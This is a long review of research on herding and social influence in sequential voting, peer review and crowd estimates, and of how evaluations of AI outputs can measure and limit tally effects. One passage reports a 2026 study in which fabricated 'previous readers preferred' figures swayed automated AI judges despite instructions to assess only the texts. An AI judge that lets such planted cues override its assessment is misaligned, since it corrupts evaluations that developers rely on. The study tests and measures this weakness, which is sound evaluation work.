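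Partial copying would produce this pattern in the sequential votes, even though it looks like the opposite of herding because late voters have the most votes to follow. An early voter can draw later voters towards their own side, while the last voter can't influence anybody. Suppose the members of a panel of five would each vote yes half of the time when judging alone, and give the votes so far a weight of 0.3, as in the tally-weight model. When the panel divides, the first voter is in the minority 28% of the time and the last voter 36% of the time. Without any influence, both figures would be 33%.

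However, later speakers were also more often in the minority when the panel voted simultaneously and members couldn't copy each other's votes. Early speakers may have set the terms of the discussion, so that the majority formed around their view. The evidence for simultaneous votes is fairly weak (*p* = 0.045), and the seating wasn't randomized as part of an experiment. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that hiding the vote count makes members independent if they have already talked.

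The study also shows that this panel sometimes voted simultaneously before 2007. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* treats all earlier meetings as sequential, so if its sample includes any of those votes, its comparison slightly understates the effect of the change.

### Reviewers who saw invented scores

Unlike the FDA's history, research on scientific peer review includes an experiment with random assignment. *Social Influence among Experts*, by Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues, describes how 277 faculty members at seven US medical schools reviewed 47 short research proposals online and gave each an overall score from 1 to 8. Most reviewers then saw a range of scores, such as "2–5", that supposedly came from other reviewers. The researchers had invented the scores and always placed the whole range above or below the reviewer's own score. A control group saw only their own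 scores again. Everyone could then revise their scores.

Reviewers who were shown other scores, which were invented, changed their own in 47% of cases. Reviewers in the control group changed none of their 30 scores. All but one of the changes were towards the invented scores, and most were by a single point.

Reviewers who saw other scores moved their own by about half a point on average. The midpoint of a 2–5 range is 2.5 points below a score of 6, so a half-point move implies a weight of about 0.2 on other people's opinions. That is between the weights Sowden and colleagues' participants gave to others, which were 0.10 in private and 0.29 in public. The figure may be higher than in ordinary reviewing, because the invented reviewers always agreed with each other and disagreed with the real one.

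Reviewers didn't know each other's identities, and only the competition's staff could see the changes, so normative influence should have been small. Informational influence more likely explains the revisions, but it didn't depend on the other reviewers' stated field. The screen described them as scientists in the reviewer's own area half of the time and as data science researchers the other half, and reviewers revised about equally often in either case.

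Women revised their scores about 13 percentage points more often than men, and the most highly cited tenth of the reviewers revised roughly 25 points less often than the rest. The researchers measured the quality of reviewers' judgments by how close their first scores came to the average of the other real reviewers. Men and women did about equally well on this measure, and being highly cited made almost no difference. When raters can revise after seeing a tally, those who revise less have more influence on the result, and they are not necessarily the most accurate.

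The organisers based the awards on the first scores only. Teplitskiy and colleagues calculated that only two of the six winners would still have won under the revised scores. Because the invented scores had nothing to do with the proposals, those changes in winners would have been noise.

### Harsh scores are harder to change

Reviewers who had given a very good score (7 or 8) lowered it 64% of the time after seeing lower scores. Those who had given a very bad score (1 or 2) raised it only 24% of the time after seeing higher ones. Reviewers whose scores fell in between revised them about half the time in either direction.

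Only reviewers who gave those middling scores were randomly shown higher or lower ones. Reviewers who gave an 8 could see only lower scores, and those who gave a 1 could see only higher ones. The difference at the extremes could therefore be due to the reviewers or their reasons. For example, a reviewer may give a 1 because of a fatal flaw, such as missing data, that a colleague's score can't fix. After Teplitskiy and colleagues controlled for reviewers' confidence and expertise and compared reviewers of the same proposal, very bad scores were still about 28 percentage points less likely to change than very good ones.

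Lane and colleagues (2022) later reported two field experiments with 369 evaluators and 97 projects, in which they randomly varied whether evaluators saw scores higher or lower than their own. Evaluators who saw lower scores reduced theirs by more points than those who saw higher scores raised theirs. In their written explanations, those who saw lower scores focused more on finding weaknesses, while the others wrote more about matters such as confidence in their own judgement, which may explain the difference. One of the two competitions appears to be the one that Teplitskiy and colleagues studied, so only the other provides new evidence.

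If criticism does spread more easily than praise, showing scores can lower the average, most of all for outputs that divide opinion. Suppose four reviewers give one proposal 8, 8, 2 and 2, and another four give a second proposal 5 each, so both average 5. If reviewers then revise by one point at the rates above, the divisive proposal drops to about 4.8, while the reviewers who all gave a 5 have no reason to change their scores. In an AI evaluation, an unconventional answer could lose to a bland one in the same way. Pairwise votes should be less prone to this asymmetry, as with the up-votes and down-votes on the news site.

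### Does it matter who argues first?

In the experiment with invented scores, reviewers saw only numbers, not arguments. A trial at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2020 tested the influence of the first argument in a discussion. Reviewers for the conference first score papers alone, and then can read each other's reviews and the authors' reply and discuss the paper online. The trial, reported in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020), covered 1,544 papers that looked borderline and on which the reviewers disagreed. For about half of the papers, chosen at random, the researchers asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion and later asked the most critical one to join in. For the rest, they asked the most critical reviewer to open it.

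The requests had the intended effect. Reviewers who opened the discussion had originally given the paper an average of 4.03 out of 6 in the group where supporters were asked to start, and 2.76 in the group where critics were. The conference accepted 21% of papers in the first group and 25% in the second. If reviewers tended to follow the first argument, the first group should have had the higher acceptance rate. The difference could easily be due to chance.

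With 1,544 papers, the trial is large enough that finding no effect is informative. Based on its confidence interval, asking supporters to speak first could raise the acceptance rate by at most about 1 percentage point. Some reviewers didn't comply, and the requests changed who opened the discussion for only about 44% of papers. For those papers, the increase could therefore be 2 or 3 points, but hardly more.

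Earlier laboratory studies found that the first solution proposed predicted a group's decision better than the members' prior opinions did. But Stelmakh and colleagues point out that the first speakers in some of those studies had chosen to speak first. Such people may be more assertive, and might have won the argument even if they had spoken later.

In the ICML trial, the spread of scores on each paper shrank by about a fifth after discussion, regardless of who spoke first, while the average score barely changed. Reviewers who opened the discussion also moved towards the average. Reviewers in both groups could see everyone's scores before the first message appeared, so only the speaking order differed. The trial therefore shows that who argues first matters little once everyone has seen all the reviews, but it didn't test what reviewers would have done without seeing them.

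### What a first score protects

ICML reviewers had all read the paper and committed to a score before the discussion, whereas FDA panel members may still be undecided when the first speaker begins. This could explain why early speakers seem to have an advantage on the heart device panel but not at the conference, though the two settings differ in many other ways. A reviewer who has already written that a paper's main proof is wrong can raise that specific point, whatever the first message argues.

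Reviewers who record a first score may still change their minds, as 47% did in the medical school experiment. But an evaluator who keeps both scores can calculate the result from the independent ones and see exactly how far people moved after looking at the others. When panel members vote in turn and nobody has recorded their earlier opinions, that information is lost, and researchers need a model like Newham and Midjord's to estimate it.

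Keeping both scores doesn't show which is better. Stelmakh and colleagues describe a study by Hofer and colleagues (2000) that compared separate groups, which the gymnastics experiment did not do. Working alone, doctors reviewed the hospital records of patients who had suffered serious complications and judged the quality of care. They then discussed their differences in pairs and judged the care again. The two doctors in a pair agreed more after talking, but doctors from different pairs did not.

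If two doctors rate a patient's care 2 and 4, and another two rate it 3 and 5, each pair might settle on its middle rating, 3 for the first pair and 4 for the second. The doctors within each pair would then agree, but the pairs' averages would still be one point apart. If both pairs had found the right rating, they would also agree with each other. The study included only 13 doctors, so it could have missed a small improvement in agreement between pairs, but a hospital that measured agreement only within pairs would have seen a large improvement.

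## When does seeing others' judgements make the result more accurate?

Suppose that only one of two outputs, A or B, answers a question correctly, and that raters judging blind pick the correct one 70% of the time. A ninth rater leans towards B, then sees that the first eight, who all voted blind, split 6 to 2 for A. Each vote for A multiplies the odds that A is correct by 0.7/0.3, and each vote for B divides them by the same amount. The ninth rater's own lean counts as a third vote for B, so the odds are

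(0.7 / 0.3)³ ≈ 12.7 to 1,

a probability of about 93%. This rater should vote for A. If the evaluator hid the tally, the rater would vote for B and almost certainly be wrong. Over many such items, a ninth rater who combined the eight earlier votes with their own view would be right about 90% of the time instead of 70%.

But this rater would have voted for A whichever way they leaned, so the vote adds no information. The count is now 7 to 2. Someone who treats these as nine independent votes would put the probability that A is correct at 98.6%, but the first eight votes, which contain all the evidence in the count, support only 96.7%. If the rater had voted for B, the count would be 6 to 3, which gives 93%, the correct probability given everything the nine raters noticed. A vote for A is more likely to be correct, but a vote for B would have made the total more informative.

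### How much weight does a tally deserve?

The 93% depends on facts that a rater can't see on the screen. In every row of this table, the rater leans towards B and sees interim results of 6 to 2 for A.

| Situation | Probability that A is correct |
|---|---|
| Everyone is right 70% of the time and voted independently | 93% |
| The item is a close call, and everyone is right 55% of the time | 65% |
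| The earlier voters are right 60% of the time, and this rater is an expert who is right 90% of the time | 36% |
| Everyone is right 70% of the time, but four of the six votes for A are copies of the other two | 30% |
| B's answer is correct but looks wrong, so people are right only 40% of the time on items like this | 23% |

In the last three cases, the rater should ignore the tally and vote for B.

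By the same reasoning, if *n* independent scores are each as accurate as a rater's own impression, the rater should give their average a weight of *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 0.91 for ten scores. The medical school reviewers who saw invented scores gave them a weight of only about 0.2. Raters may therefore give too little weight to a tally when it is trustworthy.

Even if raters made perfect use of earlier scores, the average could still be less precise than if they had scored blind. Suppose ten raters score an output in turn, each seeing all the earlier scores and giving the best estimate they can. The second rater averages the first score with their own impression, the third gives their own impression a weight of one third, and so on. The tenth score is then the average of all ten impressions, so it is as precise as the average of ten blind scores. But the first rater's impression counts towards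 all ten scores and the tenth rater's towards only one, so the average of the ten scores is only as precise as that of about six blind ones.

Showing raters other people's judgements therefore makes more sense when the evaluator will use one person's final answer, such as a senior reviewer's label, than when they will average or count everyone's answers.

### Is there an answer to get right?

Seeing others' judgements can make a rating more accurate only if the question has a correct answer. If raters are asked which of two summaries has fewer factual errors, other people's votes are evidence about the answer. But if the aim is to learn which summary users prefer, a rater who disagrees with the majority hasn't made a mistake, and switching to the majority's choice only makes the recorded preference less accurate.

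Many comparisons involve both preference and fact. A rater may prefer the more fluent of two legal memos until someone points out that it cites a case that doesn't exist. Learning this improves the rater's judgement by the rater's own standards, but the rater can't learn it from seeing that others voted 6 to 2.

Most of the experiments below used questions with known answers, because researchers can't measure accuracy without them. This makes the experiments more favourable to showing interim results than a survey of preferences would be.

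### Better forecasters, worse forecasts

In *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, Da and Huang (2019) found that seeing others' forecasts made individual forecasts more accurate but the combined forecast less accurate. They worked with Estimize, a website where finance professionals, students and others forecast companies' earnings per share. Users could normally see the current average and everyone else's forecasts before entering their own. In 2015 the researchers hid this information from randomly chosen users, and matched each of their forecasts with one made at about the same time by another user who could see it. Everyone could still see the average forecast from Wall Street analysts.

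Individual forecasts were about 0.2 cents closer to the actual earnings when users could see others' forecasts. But the average of the blind forecasts was closer than the average of the matched non-blind forecasts for 62 of 103 earnings announcements. The paper gives a p-value below 0.0001, which doesn't fit the count. A simple one-sided test of 62 out of 103 gives about 0.02, which is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence.

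An identity explains how both results can be true:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of their estimates.

Suppose a company earns 10 cents a share. Four blind forecasters say 6, 8, 12 and 16 cents, and four who can see each other's forecasts say 8, 8.5, 9 and 9.5. The second group's forecasts are much better individually, with an average squared error of 1.9 instead of 15. But the blind group's larger errors mostly cancel out, so its average is 10.5, which is off by half a cent, while the other group's is 8.75, which is off by 1.25.

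In a pilot with 13 stocks, the users who had forecast blind then saw the other forecasts and could revise their own. The average forecast was more accurate before the revisions for ten stocks, more accurate afterwards for two, and tied for one. But the differences were tiny. For Facebook, for example, the average was off by 2.27 cents before the revisions and 2.36 cents after.

Because of these results, Estimize began hiding other users' forecasts from everyone in November 2015. Across 1,641 stocks, its average forecast was more accurate than Wall Street's 57% of the time before the experiments and 64% of the time after the switch. Other changes at Estimize or on Wall Street could explain part of that rise. The gain was smaller, and not statistically significant, for stocks with more than 30 forecasts.

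### Can seeing other estimates improve the average?

In the best-known experiment on this question, information about others' answers made a group's answers more alike without clearly making their average more or less accurate. For *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had recorded in 2006. Students answered each question five times and earned money for answers close to the truth. Between rounds, they saw either nothing, the group's average or everyone's answers, depending on the question.

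When students saw others' estimates, their answers converged, but the error of the group's combined estimate did not fall significantly. By the identity above, the students' individual estimates must have improved on average. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* measured such an improvement directly. In groups of six estimating proportions, the median individual error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 points after people saw the others' answers, and then to 9.8 after a second look.

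The word "undermine" in the title refers mainly to how trustworthy the group's answers looked. As the students' answers converged, the truth tended to fall near the edge of their range or outside it, and the students became more confident. Someone consulting such a group would see close agreement and confident members, although its combined answer was hardly more accurate than before.

The design also made influence less likely to help, because a few enormous guesses distorted the displayed average. The first estimates of Switzerland's population density had an average of 2,644 people per square kilometre and a median of 130, while the true figure was 184. Lorenz and colleagues judged the groups by the geometric mean, which large guesses affect less, but showed the students the ordinary average because it was easier to understand.

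In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) randomly assigned people to a decentralised network, a centralised network or a control group without social information. They compared answers before and after people in the networks saw others' answers. In the decentralised networks, where everyone was connected to the same number of people, both individual answers and the group average became more accurate. In the centralised networks, where a few people had far more influence than the rest, the result depended on whether those few were right. Becker's 2018 dissertation of the same name describes the tasks as similar to trivia questions, such as estimating how many gumballs were in a jar.

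The average can improve if the people who are furthest off change their answers most. Suppose the true value is 100 and four people say 90, 100, 110 and 180, which averages 120. If everyone moves halfway to 120, the average stays at 120. If only the person who said 180 moves halfway, the average falls to 112.5. But the people who change their answers least aren't always the most accurate, as the medical school experiment showed.

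A running tally is closer to a centralised network than to the decentralised kind that favours accuracy. In a decentralised network, everyone answers before seeing other people's answers, and then everyone has equal influence. With a running tally, the first rater influences everyone who follows and the last rater influences nobody, so the central members are whoever happened to start.

Much of the disagreement between these experiments may come from differences in the questions participants answered. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. When the first estimates roughly followed a bell curve, groups did better if everyone had equal influence. When a few estimates were extremely high, groups did better if some members had more influence than others, because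 this reduced the effect of those estimates on the average. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) had already concluded from a mathematical model that the benefit of influence depends on how diverse and accurate the first answers are.

Raters of AI outputs therefore have less to gain than people guessing crime figures. A rater using a five-point scale can't be wrong by a factor of 14, and a vote for A or B has no extreme values. An evaluator who collects open-ended numbers can limit the effect of wild guesses by taking the median. When Lorenz and colleagues asked how many inhabitants Zurich had gained in a year, the average first estimate was 26,773, but the median was 10,000, close to the true figure of 10,067.

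### Running tallies on questions with a right answer

In *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale* (2019), Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues tested a display much closer to an item tally. They collected about 510,000 answers from 1,707 people to 1,000 questions on 50 subjects, from dog breeds to election outcomes. Some participants saw no one else's answers. Others saw the crowd's current consensus, the three most recent answers, or three answers from the most confident people. On multiple-choice questions, the consensus display listed the three most popular answers in order.

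| What participants saw | Multiple-choice questions the crowd got right | Average relative error on numerical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72% | 0.22 |
| Three most recent answers | 72% | 0.17 |
| Three most confident answers | 71% | 0.16 |
| Current consensus | 67% | 0.19 |

The consensus display made the crowd worse at multiple-choice questions, which are the most similar to pairwise votes. The first three people to answer each question never saw any other answers, so a bad start was due to chance. Crowds recovered from bad starts when they saw individual answers, but not when they saw the consensus. This may be because three separate answers can show disagreement that a consensus leaves out, but Simoiu and colleagues did not test that explanation.

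The numerical results are mixed. All three displays reduced the average relative error, but the median answer of the crowd that saw the consensus beat 63% of the individuals who had seen nothing, compared with 66% for the crowd without a display. A few questions with very large errors can affect the average error much more than the percentage of individuals beaten.

In one experiment, groups chose better explanations when voters could see earlier votes. Celis, Krafft and Kobe (2016), in *Sequential Voting Promotes Collective Discovery in Social Recommendation Systems*, ran short online courses in programming and art styles on Mechanical Turk. Ten people wrote explanations for each lesson, and groups of 25 voted for the useful ones, either with or without seeing the votes so far. About 100 new learners per group then studied the two explanations with the most votes and took a test.

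This design has the advantage of measuring quality by what people learned rather than by popularity. Learners who studied the explanations chosen with visible votes reported a significantly larger improvement in their skills than learners who studied the independently chosen ones. Their test scores were also higher, but not significantly. Professors who graded the explanations found no clear difference between the two selections.

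The result is too fragile to outweigh the evidence from Simoiu and colleagues. Each course had three groups with visible votes but only one without, so one unlucky selection could have made independent voting look bad, however many learners then studied the selected explanations. The visible-vote screen also put the leading explanations at the top, while the other screen showed them in random order. Sorting may help people find the good explanations among ten, but a rater comparing two outputs doesn't have to search.

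### Voting in turn for a shared prize

In the opening example, the ninth rater votes for A because they want their own vote to be correct. A rater who cared only about the group's decision would have a reason to vote for B. Under majority rule, one vote changes the outcome only when the other votes are evenly split. In that case, the others' evidence cancels out, so the rater should vote according to their own view.

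In *Efficiency, Equity, and Timing in Voting Mechanisms*, Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2005) asked groups of three to identify which of two jars the computer had chosen. Each member privately saw one ball, which pointed to the correct jar 75% of the time, and then voted or abstained. Every member earned 50 cents if the group was right and 10 cents if it was wrong, and voting cost 2 or 8 cents. Some groups voted simultaneously, and others voted in turn with earlier choices visible.

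Groups that voted in turn made the decision that all three balls together supported more often than groups that did not. The rates were 85% and 80% when voting cost little, and 77% and 73% when it cost more, but neither difference was statistically significant. People rarely copied earlier votes. Only 27 of the 1,860 decisions in the groups that voted in turn were votes against the person's own ball.

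The small advantage of voting in turn probably came from voters knowing when their votes were needed. Third voters abstained in 95% of the cases where their vote couldn't change the result, and groups that voted in turn had fewer ties. An evaluator can get the same benefit by having software send disputed items to extra raters, without showing those raters the vote count.

People copied far more in the urn experiment by Goeree and colleagues, which paid them for their own correct guesses, than in the experiment by Battaglini and colleagues, which paid them for the group's accuracy. Paying for the group's accuracy may therefore help people judge independently, but the two experiments differed in other ways, and Battaglini and colleagues' participants could abstain instead of copying. A shared prize can also make people less independent, as it did in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment.

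### Panels that see their own interim results

The Delphi method deliberately shows a panel its own interim results. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed it in the 1950s to collect expert forecasts without the pressures of a meeting. Panel members answer privately, receive an anonymous summary from a coordinator, and answer again, usually over two or more rounds. The summary may contain only the median and spread of the answers, or also include members' reasons.

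Delphi panels have usually been more accurate than the average of independent judgements. In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright counted 12 studies in which the panels were more accurate, two in which they were less accurate, and two ties. But researchers often use the panel's own first round as the independent average, so thinking about the question a second time could account for some of the improvement. In Lorenz and colleagues' control group, though, answering five times without feedback changed almost nothing.

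Panels also follow summaries that contain no evidence. In a 1971 report on a Delphi survey about goals for a school of education, Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant said they had told participants that a goal they had rated low had received a high rating. In the next round, participants rated it well above average, even though their answers were anonymous and they had given their first ratings before seeing any feedback.

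In a 1996 experiment by Rowe and Wright, forecasters who received other people's reasons changed their answers less than those who received only a statistical summary, but the changes they made tended to be improvements. An evaluator who judges feedback by how much agreement it produces could therefore reject the more useful kind.

### What has to be true for a display to help?

A tally is more informative when raters first answer independently, because each answer adds evidence. Without independent first answers, early errors can persist, as they did in the consensus groups of Simoiu and colleagues. But answering independently first doesn't guarantee that revised answers will be better. In Da and Huang's pilot, everyone first made a forecast without seeing the others', and the average still usually got slightly worse after people revised. This is another reason for an evaluator to keep both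 the first and the revised answers.

The first answers also need to be right more often than wrong. Simoiu and colleagues describe research by Koriat (2015) in which group deliberation improved accuracy on questions that most people got right alone and reduced it on questions that most got wrong. Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015) similarly argue in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* that when a crowd starts out biased, social influence gathers its estimates more tightly around the wrong value. For example, if most raters mistake a long answer for a thorough one, seeing the tally will persuade the few who noticed the padding to agree with the majority.

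For others' judgements to improve accuracy, a question needs a correct answer that the rater can check. The multiple-choice questions on which the consensus display did harm all had correct answers, but someone who doesn't recognise a flag can't tell whether the country most people chose is right. Jurors in the filmed Arizona trials could compare what they remembered, and they often corrected each other's mistakes.

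Reasons help because, unlike a count, they show a rater what to check, and the rater can reject a reason that turns out to be wrong. The evidence that reasons improve accuracy is encouraging but limited, and here it comes mainly from the jury recordings and Rowe and Wright's experiment. Reasons are less useful when raters are reporting their own tastes, because a persuasive colleague can change a rater's preference without finding a mistake in it.

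## How can an evaluation of AI outputs measure and limit the effect?

Whether a tally helps or harms depends on the task, so an evaluator considering one should test it on their own raters and items. The most direct test is to randomly assign raters to see no tally, an item tally ("8 prefer the left output, 2 prefer the right") or a system tally ("System A has won 62%"), and have them all judge the same pairs of outputs.

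### A randomised test with separate groups

Each condition needs several groups of raters who see only their own group's count, like the separate worlds in the Music Lab experiment. By chance, an output will then be ahead early in some groups and behind in others, so the evaluator can see how much the final result depends on the early counts.

The first ten raters in every group should vote without seeing the count. The software then shows the count to later raters in the two tally conditions and hides it in the no-tally condition. The evaluator measures the effect of the display by comparing how often later raters in each condition vote for the output that led after ten votes. The no-tally condition is needed because the leading output is often the better one, so even raters who can't see the count will choose it more than half the time.

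Each rater should stay in one condition throughout. Showing every rater a tally on half of the items would require fewer raters, but they could apply what they learn from the tallies to the other items, as the gymnastics judges did with their colleagues' scores.

The evaluator needs some items with a known answer, such as two versions of a spreadsheet, one with a planted error, to test whether the display makes individual raters more accurate. The evaluator can test whether it makes the combined result less informative by comparing how widely the groups' final counts differ. The software should also record which files raters open, in case the tally makes them read less.

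### How many votes does the test need?

Suppose that 50% of later raters in the no-tally condition vote for the early leader, and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 55%. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each condition needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.55 × 0.45) / (0.55 − 0.5)² ≈ 1,560 votes.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance.

That figure assumes every vote comes from a different person. Votes from the same rater tend to be alike, because some people follow tallies more than others. If each rater gives *m* votes, and any two votes from the same rater have a correlation of *r*, the evaluator needs 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* times as many votes. With 20 votes per rater and a correlation of 0.05, that is 1.95 times as many, or about 3,050 votes from 153 raters in each condition.

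| Share voting for the early leader | Votes per condition, one per rater | Votes per condition, 20 per rater |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 50% to 60% | 385 | 750 |
| Rises from 50% to 55% | 1,560 | 3,050 |
| Rises from 50% to 52% | 9,800 | 19,100 |
| Rises from 50% to 51% | 39,200 | 76,500 |

In the tally-weight model, an 8 to 2 count between two equal outputs raises the leader's share by 0.3*w*, so a 5-point rise corresponds to a weight *w* of about 0.17. A test large enough to detect that rise would easily detect the weight of 0.3 implied by van de Rijt's experiment.

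System tallies are much harder to test. If *w* is 0.3 and raters can see the systems' names, showing them "System A has won 62%" raises A's share by 3.6 points. If the names are hidden and raters identify the systems correctly 70% of the time, the rise is 1.4 points, and detecting it takes about 19,000 independent votes per condition. Few evaluators could collect that many, and hiding the system tally is much easier than measuring its effect.

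Measuring the spread between groups takes many groups as well as many votes. With 100 raters per group and two equally good outputs, the final vote shares of blind groups have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If raters see the count after ten blind votes and give it a weight of 0.3, the standard deviation rises to about 7 points. By a rough calculation, detecting that difference reliably takes about 80 groups in each condition. A system tally gives only one count per group, but item tallies give one for each item, so eight groups per condition that all judge eleven items provide about as much evidence.

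### Altered tallies and honest alternatives

An evaluator can measure the effect with far fewer votes by showing raters a made-up tally. Half of the raters see "8 to 2" in favor of the left output, and the other half see the reverse. If raters give the tally a weight of 0.3, the left output's share of the votes differs by 18 points between the two halves, and about 120 votes in each half are enough to detect that difference.

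*Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (Agrawal and Mamidi, 2026) applied this design to three automated judges, which return a choice or a score without written reasoning. For each pair of texts, the researchers wrote "80% of previous readers preferred this option" above one and gave the other 20%, then swapped the two figures. They also told the judges to assess only the texts. Swapping the figures changed the choice of one judge, Perplexity Decider, on 40% of 1,500 pairs of jokes and other short texts. Repeating the original request changed its choice at most 0.08% of the time.

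The swap changed the displayed share by 60 points, and Perplexity Decider's probability of choosing a given text shifted by an average of 27.8 points on the humour task. Dividing the shift by 60 gives a weight of about 0.46. Another judge, Clef Flash, shifted by 4.8 points, a weight of 0.08. These figures don't predict how people would respond, but a test on people could use the same two controls. The first repeats the same request to measure how often a judge changes its choice when the display stays the same. The second shows a neutral line about unspecified reader feedback, to separate the effect of the numbers from the effect of an extra line on the screen.

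Showing raters invented tallies deceives them. Reviewers of the experiment may object, and raters who find out may distrust everything else on the screen. The evaluator also has to keep the votes out of any real ranking, because the invented numbers will have influenced some of them.

A compromise is to show raters random samples of real votes. Suppose 100 people have judged a pair blind and split evenly. Each new rater then sees ten of those votes, chosen at random and labelled as a sample. Chance decides which output appears to lead, and about a third of the samples will be split 7 to 3 or more unevenly. Raters see nothing false, but this method needs about four times as many new votes as showing invented 8 to 2 counts, plus the 100 blind votes on each pair.

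### Looking for influence afterwards

An evaluator may discover only at the end of a project that raters could see a tally. If several groups saw different tallies for the same items, the evaluator can check whether raters agree more within groups than between them. In Hofer's study, doctors who had talked in pairs agreed more with their partners than with doctors in other pairs.

Raters in the same group may agree only slightly more often than raters in different groups, even when seeing the count has greatly reduced the information in their votes. If groups of 100 raters judge two equal outputs, see the count from the second vote on, and give it a weight of 0.3, two raters from the same group agree 50.6% of the time, and two from different groups agree 50% of the time. Yet each group provides only as much information as about 45 independent raters. The effect is easier to see in the groups'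 vote shares, which have a standard deviation of about 7.5 percentage points instead of the 5 expected from independent raters. But if the evaluator didn't assign raters to groups at random, a difference in language or training could produce the same result.

With only one group of raters, a link between good early votes and good later votes doesn't show that the tally influenced anyone, because better outputs get more votes throughout. Lederrey and West (2018), in *When Sheep Shop*, avoided this problem by comparing two beer-rating websites. They looked for beers whose first rating was among the top 15% of first ratings on one site and the bottom 15% on the other. Because the beer was the same, a later difference between the sites probably came from the first rating. The second rating was about half a standard deviation higher on the site where the first had been very high, and a difference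 was still noticeable after 20 or more ratings.

The two beer-rating sites that Lederrey and West compared show the average so far, but users choose which beers to rate. A high average could attract people who like that style of beer, which can't happen when an evaluator assigns the items. Lederrey and West also had to check that the two sites' users didn't have different tastes. An evaluator who sends the same items to two randomly chosen groups can use their method without that check.

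The order of the votes within one group can provide some evidence too, as it did in Newham and Midjord's study of FDA panels, but this check can miss even strong influence. Suppose raters give more weight to larger counts, so that each votes for A with probability (*a* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *a* is the number of votes for A among the *n* so far. The sequence A, A, B then has a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, or 1/12, and so do A, B, A and B, A, A. Every order of the same votes is equally likely, as it would be if the votes were independent. An evaluator therefore can't use one group's record to distinguish these raters from independent raters judging an output that really is better, and needs a second group.

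Early judgements can also affect the same person's later ones. *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* describes a pilot in which 109 crowd workers labelled the viewpoints of search results on zoos and social networks. Workers' first labels correlated at 0.31 with the average of their later ones, which the researchers took as a sign of anchoring. But the same correlation would arise without anchoring if some workers tended to see more support for zoos in the results than others did.

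The researchers then kept only results with a clear viewpoint, added topics and recruited workers with better records. The correlation fell to almost zero (0.04), and agreement rose from 0.21 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect. An evaluator who did the same would drop the close calls, which may be the comparisons a developer most wants to learn about.

### Protective designs and their costs

The checklist has 12 questions for people who design crowd work. One is whether the task gives workers "some notion of other people's evaluation" of the items. The researchers applied the list to 27 published studies and couldn't rule out this problem in four of them, or anchoring in 22. Only eight discussed any of the possible biases. Going through the questions takes little time, but it can only identify a risk, and the evaluator still has to change the design.

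The simplest change is to hide the vote count until voting ends. This prevents raters from conforming to the count on any kind of item, and it takes almost no effort in rating software. Raters do lose a source of interest and feedback, which matters more on public sites that depend on volunteers. Such a site could delay updates to its leaderboard, but regular visitors would still know roughly which systems are ahead.

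If an evaluator has a reason to show the tally, raters can record a blind rating before seeing it. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) describes a similar method for comparing synthetic voices in Indian languages. Raters hear two anonymous samples and submit an overall preference, which the software permanently locks before opening a second screen with questions about particular qualities. The lock is meant to stop raters from adjusting their overall choice to fit their detailed answers, but it would also protect a blind rating from a tally. A second answer takes extra time, and what raters learn from one item's tally can still affect how they rate the next. Showing all the tallies at the end of a batch would delay that effect until the next batch.

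Random order gives each output the same chance of appearing on the left or being heard first. For *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 annotators compared AI answers with real users' answers in an order randomised for each item. Random order also keeps the leading output from always appearing at the top, a placement that may have caused much of the bias in Burghardt and colleagues' experiments. Randomising is easy, but it only balances the effects of position across items. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) reports that playing audio clips one after another causes recency effects, in which the order affects listeners' ratings, and recommends finer scales than a choice between two. Random order also doesn't remove the influence of a visible item tally, because the rater can still see which output is ahead.

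Hiding the systems' names weakens the effect of a system tally but not of an item tally. It also prevents raters from answering questions that depend on knowing the system, such as whether its answers are consistent from one day to the next. An evaluator can measure how well the names are hidden by asking raters to guess which system wrote each output. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, annotators answered a similar question on the same page as their preference: which answer looked more human. To measure the effect of a tally, it would be safer to ask after the vote, so that the question doesn't encourage raters to think about the source before voting.

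### Voting alternately for A and B

Some panels vote aloud, so they can't hide the running count. *Group-Decision Making With Balanced Procedures* (Boyer-Kassem and Imbert, 2024) proposes a voting order that keeps the count as even as possible. The chair asks whether anyone is willing to vote for A. Once someone volunteers, the chair asks for a vote for B, then another for A, and so on. When nobody volunteers for one side, all the remaining votes go to the other.

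In a model used to test the idea, each person has a private view between 0 and 1. People with views up to 0.5 favour A, which sits at 0.25, and the rest favour B, which sits at 0.75. When people vote aloud, they mix their own view with the average of the votes so far and choose the option closer to the result.

In one example, five people have views of 0.18, 0.48, 0.58, 0.59 and 0.76, and each gives the earlier votes and their own view equal weight. The three with views above 0.5 privately favour B. If the five vote in the order 0.48, 0.76, 0.18, 0.58, 0.59, A wins by 4 to 1, because the last two follow the count instead of their own view. In the balanced procedure, the chair might call for a vote for A first, and the person at 0.48 might volunteer. Only the person at 0.76 is then willing to vote for B against a count of 1 to 0. After the person at 0.18 votes for A, the person at 0.59 is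 willing to vote for B because the count is less one-sided. The person at 0.58 does not want to vote for A, so the last vote goes to B, which wins by 3 to 2.

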